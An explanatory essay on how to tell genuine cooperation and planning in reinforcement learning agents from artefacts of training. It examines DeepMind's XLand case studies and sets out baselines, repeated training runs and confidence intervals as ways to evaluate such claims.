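# Teamwork and planning in reinforcement learning agents: learned skill or accident of training?

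## Reinforcement learning agents, and what "real" and "accidental" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated room or a physical workspace, and some of its actions bring numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward, and with enough attempts this can produce expert play in chess or Go. It can also produce behaviour that looks like teamwork or planning, such as waiting for a partner, building a ramp, or passing up a small reward for a larger one later. People who call such behaviour an accident of training may mean several different things, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

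### How the agents learn

Box Pushing is a standard small task for two agents. The version in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) puts two agents, one large box and two small ones on a six-by-six grid. Either agent can push a small box alone, but the large box moves only when both push together. *ToMacVF* (2025), which uses the same task, gives the team +100 for getting the large box to the goal area and +10 for a small one. The team loses 10 when an agent pushes the large box alone or runs into the boundary.

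At every time step, each agent receives an observation, which here is only the content of the cell in front of it (a teammate, a wall, a box or nothing). It then takes an action, such as turning or stepping forward. The policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, is usually a neural network, though a table is enough for tiny tasks. An agent can infer little about its partner's location from one cell, so a good policy also needs some memory of earlier observations.

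Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this discounted return as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the pair could deliver the large box fifteen steps from now, or a small one in five. With γ = 0.99 the large box is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁵, about 86, and the small one about 9.5. With γ = 0.5 the figures are 0.003 and 0.31, and the best policy ignores the large box. The rewards are the same in both cases. Whether the agents end up looking like a team can hang on one number that a programmer picked.

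An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Some learning methods then raise the probability of actions that were followed by a better return than usual. Q-learning, another common method, estimates the return that each action will bring in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. Neither approach needs a component that predicts how an action will change the situation. Agents that lack this component are called model-free, and the lack of it is why apparent planning in them is interesting.

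The box task can be simplified to one decision per agent, large box or small box, without discounting. If both agents choose the large box, the team earns 100. If both choose small ones, it earns 20. If they split, the +10 for the small box and the −10 for the lone push cancel out, and the team earns nothing. An agent whose partner chooses the large box with probability p therefore expects 100p from choosing the large box and 20(1 − p) from choosing a small one, so the large box is better only when p is above one sixth. Two untrained agents moving at random may never choose the large box that often, and they can settle permanently into collecting small boxes. Another pair, with a luckier start, may settle into moving the large one. Both habits are stable because neither agent gains by changing alone.

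Murphy warns that the results of reinforcement learning experiments can vary a great deal, so one training run, from a single random starting point (a seed), is weak evidence about what a method generally produces. Researchers also save copies of the agent during training, called checkpoints, to see when a behaviour appeared and whether it lasted.

The agent also needs a partner to push the box with, which self-play can provide. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. Such a partner has the right level of skill and needs no separate training, but it shares all the agent's habits. Two copies that always approach the box from the left will meet there even if neither has learned to look for the other.

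So far the grid has stayed the same, so an agent could simply memorise a route. Memorising stops working if a program generates a new layout for each episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish). "Open-ended" learning goes further. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes it as a setting in which the designers know the set of possible tasks but fix no final one. The agent trains on a sequence of tasks, often chosen to suit its current level, and then faces tasks that the designers left out of training.

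The term has no agreed definition beyond that. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, discuss a proposal that a system is open-ended if what it produces stays both novel and learnable for an observer. They object that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable policies without getting better at anything. Their own definition is based on whether the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward can keep growing in proportion to time. So far they have worked it out only for very simple decision problems. Their objection is useful well beyond those problems, because a stream of new behaviour is easy to mistake for growing skill.

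### Emergent behaviour, heuristics and capabilities

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) finds that researchers in different fields use "emergence" differently and often tie it to the observer's surprise, which fades with familiarity. A more workable definition of emergent behaviour is behaviour that training produced although no one programmed or explicitly rewarded it. By this definition, waiting beside the large box until the partner arrives is emergent, but delivering the box is not, because delivery is rewarded explicitly.

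Researchers therefore need to check what the reward encodes before calling teamwork emergent. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, point out that earlier reinforcement learning work on joint box-pushing relied on rewards that explicitly encoded the desired collective behaviour. The teamwork those robots learned was not emergent, because the rewards specified it.

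A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works in many situations but isn't the best response in every one. An example is "push whatever box is in front of you", which earns small rewards on most layouts but loses 10 points whenever the box is large and the partner is elsewhere. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes what its agents learned in similar terms, as behaviour that applies widely but is seldom optimal for a particular task.

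A capability is something an agent can do reliably over a stated range of conditions. "These agents can cooperate" is too vague to check, but we could test the claim "This pair delivers the large box in at least 95 of 100 episodes, from any starting position on a six-by-six grid, when both agents are copies of the same policy." A capability can rest on a heuristic, and often rests on a clumsy one. Philosophers have stricter definitions, but this one is enough for most of the experiments.

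### Three kinds of accident

The simplest kind of accident is a lucky episode. If two agents are already in position behind the large box and each picks among four actions at random, they will both push on any given step with probability 1/16, so anyone who records enough episodes will eventually film them pushing together. Random movement can also look like tactics. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained pairs of predators to hunt prey on small grids and compared them with predators that moved at random. On the five-by-five grid, the trained predators took up positions on opposite sides of a prey less often than the random ones in 21 of 24 comparisons, so a filmed pincer movement would usually have been better evidence of random movement than of training.

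A by-product is different because training did produce it, though the designers had something else in mind when they set the reward, the mix of tasks or the physics. Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly. In the box task, the 10-point penalty for pushing alone could teach an agent to hang back until its partner arrives, which would look like consideration. If every training layout placed the large box between the two agents, walking forward and pushing would look like a planned meeting.

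Designers can prevent some by-products. Murphy describes a kind of bonus, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a situation is, s is the situation before the action and s′ is the one after it. These bonuses add up to a constant over an episode, so the soccer agent gains nothing by toggling. The protection is weaker with several agents. Atif and Atif cite a result that such bonuses can still change which stable outcome the group reaches. A bonus for standing near the large box might get a pair to drop the small-box habit.

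Behaviour that comes from a coding default has nothing to do with the task. In the predator experiments, every entry in the Q-learning table started at zero and most rewards were negative, so actions an agent had never tried looked better than those it had, and they tied with each other. The usual default breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, which here was a move to the right. On an eight-by-eight grid, even after 200,000 training episodes, agents that learned separately were in a situation where they had never tried their top-rated action 51 to 82% of the time, so the tie rule determined many of their moves.

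Predators with the same tie rule tended to drift in the same direction, and a statistical measure of how well one predator's moves predicted the other's rose in all twelve comparisons. The study's other measures showed no coordination. When Atif and Atif made every agent break ties at random, the winner in their comparison of two learning methods also changed in four of six settings. They note that exact ties are rare in neural networks, so this artefact may not appear in many other systems, but the agents' limited experience that lies behind it probably does.

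Every learned behaviour is a product of training, so calling one a "by-product" does not count against it. I think treating the word as a criticism is the most common confusion in this subject.

Everything an agent does after training comes from its rewards, its tasks, its simulated physics and its code. An agent that learned to wait because pushing alone lost it 10 points may wait every time, with any partner, on any grid, and that would be a dependable skill even though it came from a simple penalty. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), which announced the agents that Stooke and colleagues trained in a generated 3D world called XLand, describes behaviours that "often appear to be accidental" and yet occur consistently, which is a contradiction only if "accidental" means lucky.

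### Four questions that experiments can answer

**Does the behaviour recur?** Answering this requires counting the behaviour over many episodes, comparing it with a random baseline (the score of agents that act at random in the same situation), and repeating the training several times. Atif and Atif trained ten runs per condition and, among other requirements, accepted a difference only if it went the same way in at least eight. Recurrence rules out luck but not a coding default, which will appear in every run because every run uses the same code.

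**Does the behavior depend on what it seems to respond to?** If an agent waits at the large box for its partner, removing the partner or substituting one that moves at random should change how long it waits. If it always waits four steps and then pushes, it isn't responding to the partner. To test apparent planning, an experimenter can change a future consequence by visibly blocking the far end of one of two routes, while leaving the next few steps the same, and see whether the agent turns away before it reaches the block.

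A deliberate change of this kind is necessary. Atif and Atif hoped their measure of linked moves would detect predators responding to each other, but it also rose when both merely reacted to the same situation. The task score can also mislead. Matsumoto and colleagues distinguish "coordinated" tasks, which one robot could finish alone, from "collaborative" tasks, which need more than one. The large-box task is collaborative, so removing a partner ruins the score whatever the agents have learned. The experimenter therefore has to look at what the remaining agent does.

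Their own robots learned to clear boxes from a shared floor by imitating a human operator, not from reward. When ten robots worked together, the policy trained mainly on demonstrations among motionless robots did better than the one trained among moving robots. Robots in such a group may need to do little more than treat their teammates as obstacles to keep traffic orderly.

**Does it carry over to new conditions?** Researchers test this with tasks kept out of training, altered physics and unfamiliar partners. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an agent that trained against a single fixed opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. It lost by 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent of the same design that had trained with self-play, so its skill was real but very narrow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that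 the remedy is varied, open-ended training, because agents that have met many kinds of challenge cope better with new tasks and partners. Tests like these help establish the range of conditions in which an agent has a skill, and any claim about the skill has to state that range.

Two agents can behave alike through different mechanisms. One might compare possible futures before it moves, which is roughly what decision-time planning means, while the other relies on many reactions that happen to fit the situation. To tell them apart, researchers look for particular information in the network's internal activity, change that activity to see whether the behaviour changes too, or repeat the training with one part of the setup removed.

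*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how effective exploration emerges in an algorithm that receives a single goal and no external reward. It shows mathematically that the algorithm's training objective acts like a hidden reward for reaching places whose internal representations resemble that of the goal. Searching a region without finding the goal lowers this resemblance, so the agent moves on. The theory predicts that the agent will head for places with representations similar to the goal's, even when those places are far from the goal, and experiments confirmed this. When Bastankhah and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm as a table, the same exploration appeared, so it did not depend on a neural network. They attribute it to the algorithm's low-dimensional representations of places.

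## Single recorded episodes: tool use and experimentation in XLand

DeepMind's remark about behaviour that looks accidental concerned the agents of XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of each game. Stooke and colleagues report many statistics and describe three recorded episodes in detail. In the first, an agent changes its target partway through. In the second, it reaches a high floor by walking up a slab it has thrown there. In the third, it moves three cubes around for most of a minute until they satisfy a puzzle. The episodes need close examination because the training method often suggests a different explanation from the one the pictures suggest.

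### Worlds, goals and the missing reward

An XLand world is a walled rectangle of floor tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between them. The program arranges the tiles according to rules about which can be next to each other, then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and flat slabs in three colours. A player sees the world in first person as a 96-by-72-pixel image. It can pick up and carry objects, and it has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes at normal speed.

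Goals are logical formulas. Their parts are predicates, statements about the scene that are either true or false, such as near(black cube, purple cube), which is true when the two cubes are within a metre of each other. Four relations (near, on, see and hold), applied to players, objects and floors, give 212 predicates. A goal can also contain alternatives, or options. Written out in full, one of the examples that Stooke and colleagues give is

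(hold(me, purple sphere) ∧ near(me, yellow sphere)) ∨ (near(me, yellow sphere) ∧ see(me, opponent) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The player can hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or stand near the yellow sphere while looking at an opponent who isn't holding it. Every time step at which the formula is true earns 1, and every other step earns 0.

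The agent receives its goal as a small table of numbers marking which predicates each option requires or forbids, though DeepMind calls the goal a text description. It never receives its reward, which only the training algorithm uses, so it has to work out whether the goal has come true from what it observes.

During training, the designers used the correct answers to teach one part of the network to predict which of the goal's predicates were currently true. These predictions feed into the part that chooses actions. Because the agent was trained directly to tell whether a goal holds, some of the later claims about it "recognising" success are less surprising than they sound.

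### Five generations of training

Stooke and colleagues trained five successive generations of agents. A program proposed tasks and accepted only those on which the agent clearly beat random actions but did not yet reliably score high, so the tasks changed as the agent improved. Each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks, according to DeepMind. That is roughly 850 years of play at normal speed.

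The first two generations learned under an unusual reward called self reward-play:

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t. The modified reward is 1 whenever the goal goes from unmet to met, or back again. If the goal is to have a black pyramid on an orange floor, an agent that has just put it there gets its next reward by taking it off. This was meant to get agents to handle objects. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't see its score may lose reward by touching anything, so it learns to leave objects alone. Generations three to five went back to the ordinary reward, which agents get for keeping the goal met.

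Every generation after the first also spent its first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, but only at steps that followed an unrewarded one. The third generation therefore learned what to do when it wasn't scoring from an agent that had been rewarded only for changing the state of the world. This imitation is a likely source of the throwing and shuffling in the recorded episodes, but Stooke and colleagues did not test that, and the agents had two further generations in which to lose the habit.

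### An agent changes its target

The first episode gives the agent three options, each a single predicate. The two relevant ones are to put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere or on an orange floor. At the start, the pyramid and the floor are in view and the sphere is behind the agent. The agent picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere comes into view, and the agent carries the pyramid to it instead and stays there with both objects in sight.

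Stooke and colleagues plot the network's value estimates beside the episode. These are predictions of the discounted return still to come. One curve is for the whole goal, and each of the others predicts the return if the agent pursued a single option until the end. At first the whole-goal curve is closest to the curve for the orange floor. When the sphere appears, the curve for the sphere option jumps and the whole-goal curve follows it. Stooke and colleagues see this as a hint of "intentional decisions about which options to satisfy".

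But the designers had built the network to make this comparison. A component called the goal-attention module estimates a value for the whole goal and for every option. It then blends the internal states that go with them, using the weights

αᵢ = exp(vᵢ/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/0.1)

where vᵢ is the estimate for candidate i and the sum runs over all candidates. Dividing by 0.1 exaggerates small differences. If two candidates' estimates differ by 0.3, the higher one gets about 95% of the weight, so the module comes close to picking a winner.

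Training also penalized the agent when its estimate for the whole goal was lower than its estimate for the best option. A perfect player's estimate for the whole goal would never be lower, because an extra way to score can't reduce the best achievable score. On goals with several options, the trained agent's estimates followed this rule about 90% of the time. The curves in the episode therefore show a property that training had explicitly encouraged.

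The comparison was part of the design, so it doesn't count as emergent behaviour, but the agent did learn the estimates. Nobody programmed in the fact that a sphere in plain view is worth more than a floor with no obvious route to it, and getting that right in an unfamiliar world is an achievement.

Even so, the film also fits a much simpler rule, which is to carry the object to whichever visible target looks closest. An experimenter could test this by putting the sphere in plain sight across a gap that the agent can't cross. An agent following the simple rule would head for the sphere anyway, while one with a good estimate of each option's return would not. XLand suits this test because a given world always starts in the same state, so the experimenter could rerun the episode with the sphere moved or missing. When Stooke and colleagues replaced the goal-attention module with a simpler design,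 the score at the 10th percentile of tasks fell by about 30%, but they don't report whether the agents without the module still switched targets.

### A slab becomes a ramp

In the second episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp leads to. The program that generated the training worlds could not produce this situation, so the agent can't have memorised a solution.

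The agent first moves around a red block, as if looking for a way up, then starts throwing objects. Around five seconds in, a slab lands partly on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it there with its gadget. A moment later, the frozen slab and the pyramid are both in front of the agent, and its value estimate climbs rapidly. It walks up the slab and reaches the pyramid.

The freezing is the best evidence of skill in any of the three episodes. The agent froze a slab, which could serve as a ramp, when the slab was in the right position, and then had five seconds to use it. Slabs are the only kind of object that appears in none of the 212 predicates, so no goal or reward in training had been defined in terms of them.

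Stooke and colleagues cautiously suggest that the agent may have been throwing the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or that it was merely "trying to increase the entropy of the environment" (making it more disordered) because it didn't know what to do. On the second account, the agent never set out to build a ramp, and one formed by chance as it threw the objects around.

On that account, the agent still deserves some credit, because it had to use the ramp once it was there. But the freezing could also be a habit. In training, the gadget is useful for stopping spheres that roll away, and a slab that has just landed is also moving. To tell, we would need to know how many other objects the agent froze for no purpose, in this episode and in others.

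The value curve, if anything, supports the messy account. It rises once the slab is in place and the pyramid is in view, not when the agent picks up the slab. If the network had predicted from the start that the agent would reach the pyramid at around ten seconds, or 75 steps, its estimate should have begun at nearly half its later level. The discount factor in training was 0.99, and 0.99⁷⁵ is about 0.47. The sharp late rise suggests that the network predicted success only when a route was visible. This is weak evidence against foresight, since the value estimate is only one of the network's outputs and training had not prepared the network for a world without a ramp.

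DeepMind also posted three clips in which the agents use objects to reach a purple pyramid in a single hand-written task, each time in a different way, so they succeeded more than once. The variety is evidence against a fixed routine, but a habit of throwing things around would also produce it. Data on where the objects went would be more informative. An agent that is trying to make a ramp should throw objects towards the ledge more often than away from it, and should prefer slabs to spheres, which are useless for climbing. Neither the announcement nor the paper includes such counts.

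### Fifty seconds with three cubes

The third agent is in a big open room with three cubes and the goal

near(black cube, purple cube) ∧ near(yellow cube, purple cube) ∧ ¬near(black cube, yellow cube)

The solution is to put the purple cube in the middle, with the black and yellow cubes close to it but more than a metre from each other. The agent begins by bringing all three together, which leaves the black and yellow cubes too close to each other. At about ten seconds it turns to look at the arrangement, then starts moving the cubes again. It repeats this for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it happens on an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks at it, and leaves the cubes alone.

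The puzzle is logically easy, because three predicates have only eight combinations of true and false, and one of those combinations earns reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that it is much harder physically, since the cubes can lie almost anywhere and very few placements work. Gathering the cubes first removes much of that difficulty. Once all three are close together, the agent only has to move one of the outer cubes a little further out, and aimless shuffling will eventually do that.

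The stopping is harder to explain than the shuffling. It can't be a reaction to reward, because the agent never receives any. If the agent reliably stops at correct arrangements and carries on at near misses, then it is checking its work, at least in a functional sense. Each part of this behaviour has a possible source in training, which would make the experimentation a by-product. Self reward-play rewarded early generations for rearranging things, the predicate predictor learned to recognise a correct arrangement, and the ordinary reward favoured leaving it undisturbed.

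However, Stooke and colleagues write that the agent still looks "clearly not content" after solving the puzzle, judging by its value estimate and internal activity. By then, it was collecting reward at every step. According to DeepMind's summary, the agents stop because they recognise the correct state, but the paper's own indicators showed little sign that this agent had done so. Perhaps the success was reflected in the predicate predictor but not in the value estimate, or perhaps the agent stopped for some unrelated reason. An experimenter could nudge the yellow cube slightly too close to the black one and see whether the shuffling starts again.

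Stooke and colleagues also infer from the behaviour and the value curve that the agent is "initially confused". The curve gives little support for this, because discounted value is low when a reward is distant as well as when it is doubtful. Fifty seconds is 375 steps, and 0.99³⁷⁵ is about 0.02, so even a network that predicted success at 50 seconds with certainty would start with an estimate at around 2% of its later level.

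A later XLand project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, made this kind of learning an explicit aim of training. Each episode consists of several trials, so the agent can use what it learns in an early trial to earn reward in a later one. The agent adapts to unfamiliar hand-written tasks as efficiently as humans do. Reinforcement learning in XLand can therefore produce effective trial and error when the training rewards it. It remains unclear whether the 2021 agent was experimenting in this sense or only shuffling things around until it stopped.

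### "Content", "optimistic" and "understands"

Each of the three episodes also comes with a series of round, coloured maps of activity inside the goal-attention module. To make them, Stooke and colleagues recorded the network's activity at 180,000 moments in test episodes. They then fitted a Kohonen network, without using labels, to produce a disc of 900 points where each point stands for a cluster of similar activity patterns and neighbouring points stand for similar clusters. Afterwards they checked how often a given property, such as "the goal is currently satisfied", was true of the moments belonging to each point.

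They counted a property as represented if they could guess it from the map with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on true and false cases, so blind guessing scores 50%. By this standard, the network carries information about whether its goal is satisfied. This result rests on thousands of episodes and is solid. The network has to combine its observations with the formula to get this information, although the predicate predictor had been trained to supply much of it.

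The captions beside the episodes go further than this. "Optimistic" is a label for a value estimate above a fixed threshold, and "early in the episode" covers roughly the first half. "Content" is based on a comparison of two pictures. The map at ten seconds in the ramp episode looks very similar to the map at the end of the yellow-sphere episode, and Stooke and colleagues say they recognise the pattern as one that appears when the agent is content, meaning that the activity resembles that of an agent that has reached its goal. The word is harmless as a nickname for that pattern, but there is no support for it as a claim about how the agent feels, and matching two pictures by eye is a loose test even of the resemblance.

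DeepMind told the public that the agents are "aware of the basics of their bodies and the passage of time". The closest findings in the paper are that the network's internal activity differs depending on whether the agent is holding an object, and between the first and second halves of an episode. Whether the agent is holding something is one of the network's inputs, so finding it in the internal activity mostly shows that the input reached that part of the network.

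"Understands" is better supported, at least if it means that the network can relate a scene to a goal. Even in that sense, the understanding is narrow. Stooke and colleagues found signs that the network tracks the predicates relevant to the option it is pursuing, but no sign that it tracks all the predicates in its goal. The maps also can't show whether the agent uses this information, because nobody changed the network's activity to see what the agent would do.

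### From a film to a claim about the agent

Elsewhere in their study, Stooke and colleagues played 1,000 episodes for each pairing of agents in their multiplayer games, and used 500 tasks to test what happens when the goal changes mid-episode. But for the three case studies, neither the main text nor the appendices give the number of episodes, the rule for choosing them or a success rate.

In an appendix, Stooke and colleagues mark whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state in each of their hand-written test tasks. The only relevant entry is "Tool Use Climb 1", in which the agent must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. It is marked with a cross, meaning the agent never reached a rewarding state. The task description closely fits the ramp episode. If the two are the same task, the table contradicts the film. If they are different, the agent never succeeded at a task very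 similar to its most impressive feat.

This makes DeepMind's statement on intention hard to assess. DeepMind concedes in its announcement that the environment makes it "difficult to pinpoint intentionality", and the remark about accidents follows directly. The word "consistently" in that remark is a claim about frequency, and even a high success rate would leave the question of intention open. The claim may be well founded for cooperation between copies of an agent, which the announcement discusses just beforehand and for which the paper gives counts. For the ramps and the cubes, the public evidence is a handful of films.

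The first outside reactions mostly concerned the agents' generality. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explainer for non-specialists, calls their level of generality "entirely unprecedented" for reinforcement learning. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared the agents to GPT-1, the small language model that began OpenAI's series leading to GPT-3. He saw them as a proof of concept for goal-directed AI and thought two more papers and far more computing power might produce the equivalent of GPT-3.

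Kokotajlo also granted that the agents did not seem smart and appeared to follow fairly simple general strategies, so his comparison doesn't depend on a generous reading of the films. He was betting on what larger agents with longer training would do, and even an agent that merely throws things around when stuck could be the starting point. Another early reader replied to the sceptics that this strategy only sounds simple, because it is hard for this kind of agent to learn when to use it. That is a fair point, but the films don't show how well the agent had learned this, because they don't include occasions when throwing things was a bad idea.

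The ramp episode is enough to show that XLand's physics lets a slab serve as a ramp, and that this network can produce the whole sequence of throwing, freezing and climbing in a world unlike any it had trained in. But an agent that manages this in nine attempts out of ten could produce the same recording as one that manages it once in a thousand, particularly if someone chose the recording after watching many. The recording also doesn't show why the agent threw the slab. To find out, the researchers would have to run the episode from the same starting state many times, then remove the pyramid and see whether the agent still throws things at the ledge.

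## Telling skill from luck: baselines, repeated training runs and selection

A success rate means little without a comparison. If an agent reached the XLand pyramid in one episode out of three, that could reflect a rough skill or just what usually happens when an agent throws a lot of objects at a ledge. Researchers can tell these apart with a few controls, most of them easy to run.

### What to compare the agent with

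The simplest baseline is an agent that picks every action at random, and its score can be surprisingly high. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find and pick up a red ball within 32 steps on a small grid. An agent acting at random succeeded on 15.6% of one set of maps. A trained agent that succeeded on 20% of them would have learned very little, but a video of only its successes wouldn't show that.

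To filter XLand's training tasks against random play, Stooke and colleagues ran the agent and a random policy for ten episodes each on every proposed task. They also show a random agent's score in their test of what happens when the goal changes mid-episode, but they give no such score for the ramp.

The meaning of a random agent's score also depends on the environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that random actions would hardly change the world in the building game Minecraft but could do great damage in other environments. XLand is probably closer to Minecraft, because a random agent would seldom produce the coherent series of actions needed to lift, carry and throw a slab.

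Testing an agent that does nothing can expose tasks that reward inaction. In XLand, a goal such as keeping two cubes apart may be met from the first step. τ-bench, which tests how language-model agents handle customer requests, had the same flaw. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Some customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, so the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, and the scoring mostly checked the database's final state. In power-grid control, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers often compare trained agents with a do-nothing agent and a "greedy" one, which simulates one step ahead and takes the action with the best immediate result. The greedy agent does well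 enough that a trained agent that comes close to it is usually quite good.

Comparing a finished agent with an early checkpoint shows what training added, because both have the same network and the same possible actions. Even an untrained network can differ from random play. Reveron-Fonseca's networks initially succeeded on 11 to 12% of the test maps, where random actions succeeded on 14.1%. Stooke and colleagues compared their last two generations of agents in this way. In one task, the agent earned reward while a sphere was off the bottom floor and the agent wasn't holding it. The older agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward as it fell. The newer agent threw the sphere up a slope and blocked its way down.

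None of these comparisons settles the ramp question, because the trained agent may throw far more often than the others. Testing this requires a random agent that throws as many objects per episode as the trained agent, but at random moments and in random directions. In the predator study, Atif and colleagues instead kept the prey constant by testing their random predators against the same trained prey.

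### The ramp with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an unaimed throw has a 1% chance of leaving a slab where it can serve as a ramp, and that an agent throws 40 times in an episode. The chance of at least one ramp is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Blind throwing therefore makes a ramp in a third of all episodes. Twenty recordings would contain six or seven ramps on average, which is plenty for a video, and the chance that they contain none is about 1 in 3,000.

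A random agent that throws only twice per episode would make a ramp in 2% of episodes. Compared with that baseline, 33% looks like a sixteenfold improvement, but the entire difference comes from throwing more.

Now suppose the trained agent makes a ramp in 60 of 100 episodes and the matched random thrower in 33 of 100. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.33 × 0.67/100) ≈ 0.068

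The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 14 to 40 points, so luck in the throws is no longer a good explanation. With the same rates over only 20 episodes each, the interval would run from −3 to 57 points, and luck would still be a reasonable explanation.

The skill behind the 27 points could be quite modest. An agent that makes 40 throws per episode needs a success rate of 2.3% per throw, instead of 1%, to make a ramp in 60% of episodes.

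The difference also doesn't show where the agent's advantage comes from, because the random thrower matches the agent only in the number of throws. The agent may stand closer to the ledge because training taught it to approach its target, which is on the ledge. It may pick up more slabs because they happen to lie nearby, or freeze anything that moves. Each of these behaviours would raise the rate without any aiming.

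An experimenter could test whether the advantage comes from aim by overwriting the direction of each throw and leaving the trained network to control everything else. If the rate fell from 60% to 33%, direction would account for the advantage. If it stayed at 60%, the advantage would lie in where the agent stands, what it throws or what it freezes. A baseline that matched the agent in every respect would leave no difference to measure, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which part of the behaviour is supposed to be the skill.

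The choice of outcome needs the same care. A random thrower that makes a ramp will usually wander off without climbing it. An experimenter who counted only arrivals at the pyramid would mistake the trained agent's ability to climb a ramp for an ability to build one.

### A hundred episodes from one training run

The interval of 14 to 40 points describes one trained network. All 100 of its episodes depend on the same random starting weights, order of training tasks and chance events in early exploration, so they count as only one observation of whether the training method tends to produce ramp-builders. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore uses training runs, not test examples, as its unit of evidence when it compares reward schemes.

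Reveron-Fonseca uses a formula that makes the point precisely. If we leave out its terms for differences between maps, the variance of a method's average score is

σ²(runs)/R + σ²(episodes)/(R × E)

where R is the number of training runs, E is the number of episodes per run, and the two σ² terms measure how much scores vary between runs and between episodes of the same run. More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 60%. One run with 100 episodes estimates that average with a typical error of about 16 points. Raising the number of episodes to 10,000 only gets this down to 15. Ten runs with ten episodes each, which is 100 episodes again, bring it down to 7.

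XLand trained a population of agents in each generation, but not independently. The training program periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, and the best agent of each generation taught the next. The final agents are therefore closely related, and their agreement is weak evidence about what a new training run from scratch would produce.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 training runs per method. When all 50 runs usually reached the second phase of a task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run would do so was 92.9 to 100%, and when none did, it was 0 to 7.1%. By the same formula, a single run that shows a behaviour gives an interval of about 21 to 100% for the chance that a new run would show it too.

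The best-known warning about variation between runs came from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that this can happen but not how often. Their comparison of software doesn't depend on choosing a split. Three implementations of the same algorithm, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson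 and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale by training each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small sets from those runs to see what a researcher with less computing power would have reported. Most published work on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Median scores from so few runs varied widely, and one algorithm that had looked worse than another in published results was probably better. Reducing the uncertainty in the median to an acceptable level took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

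Since few laboratories can afford that, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers. They calculated these with the bootstrap, which recomputes the result thousands of times from random redraws of the runs. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. It varies less than a median and is less sensitive to outliers than an ordinary mean. It suits comparisons between algorithms but not the study of unusual behaviour. If one run in ten learns to build ramps, the interquartile mean on that task will exclude that run.

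### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have partly adopted this advice. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice, though it still considers reproducibility a significant concern. *CIG* (2026), which proposes an exploration method, uses five runs and reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, calling this the "community accepted way". *RL-IF* (2026) reports standard errors from as few as three runs.

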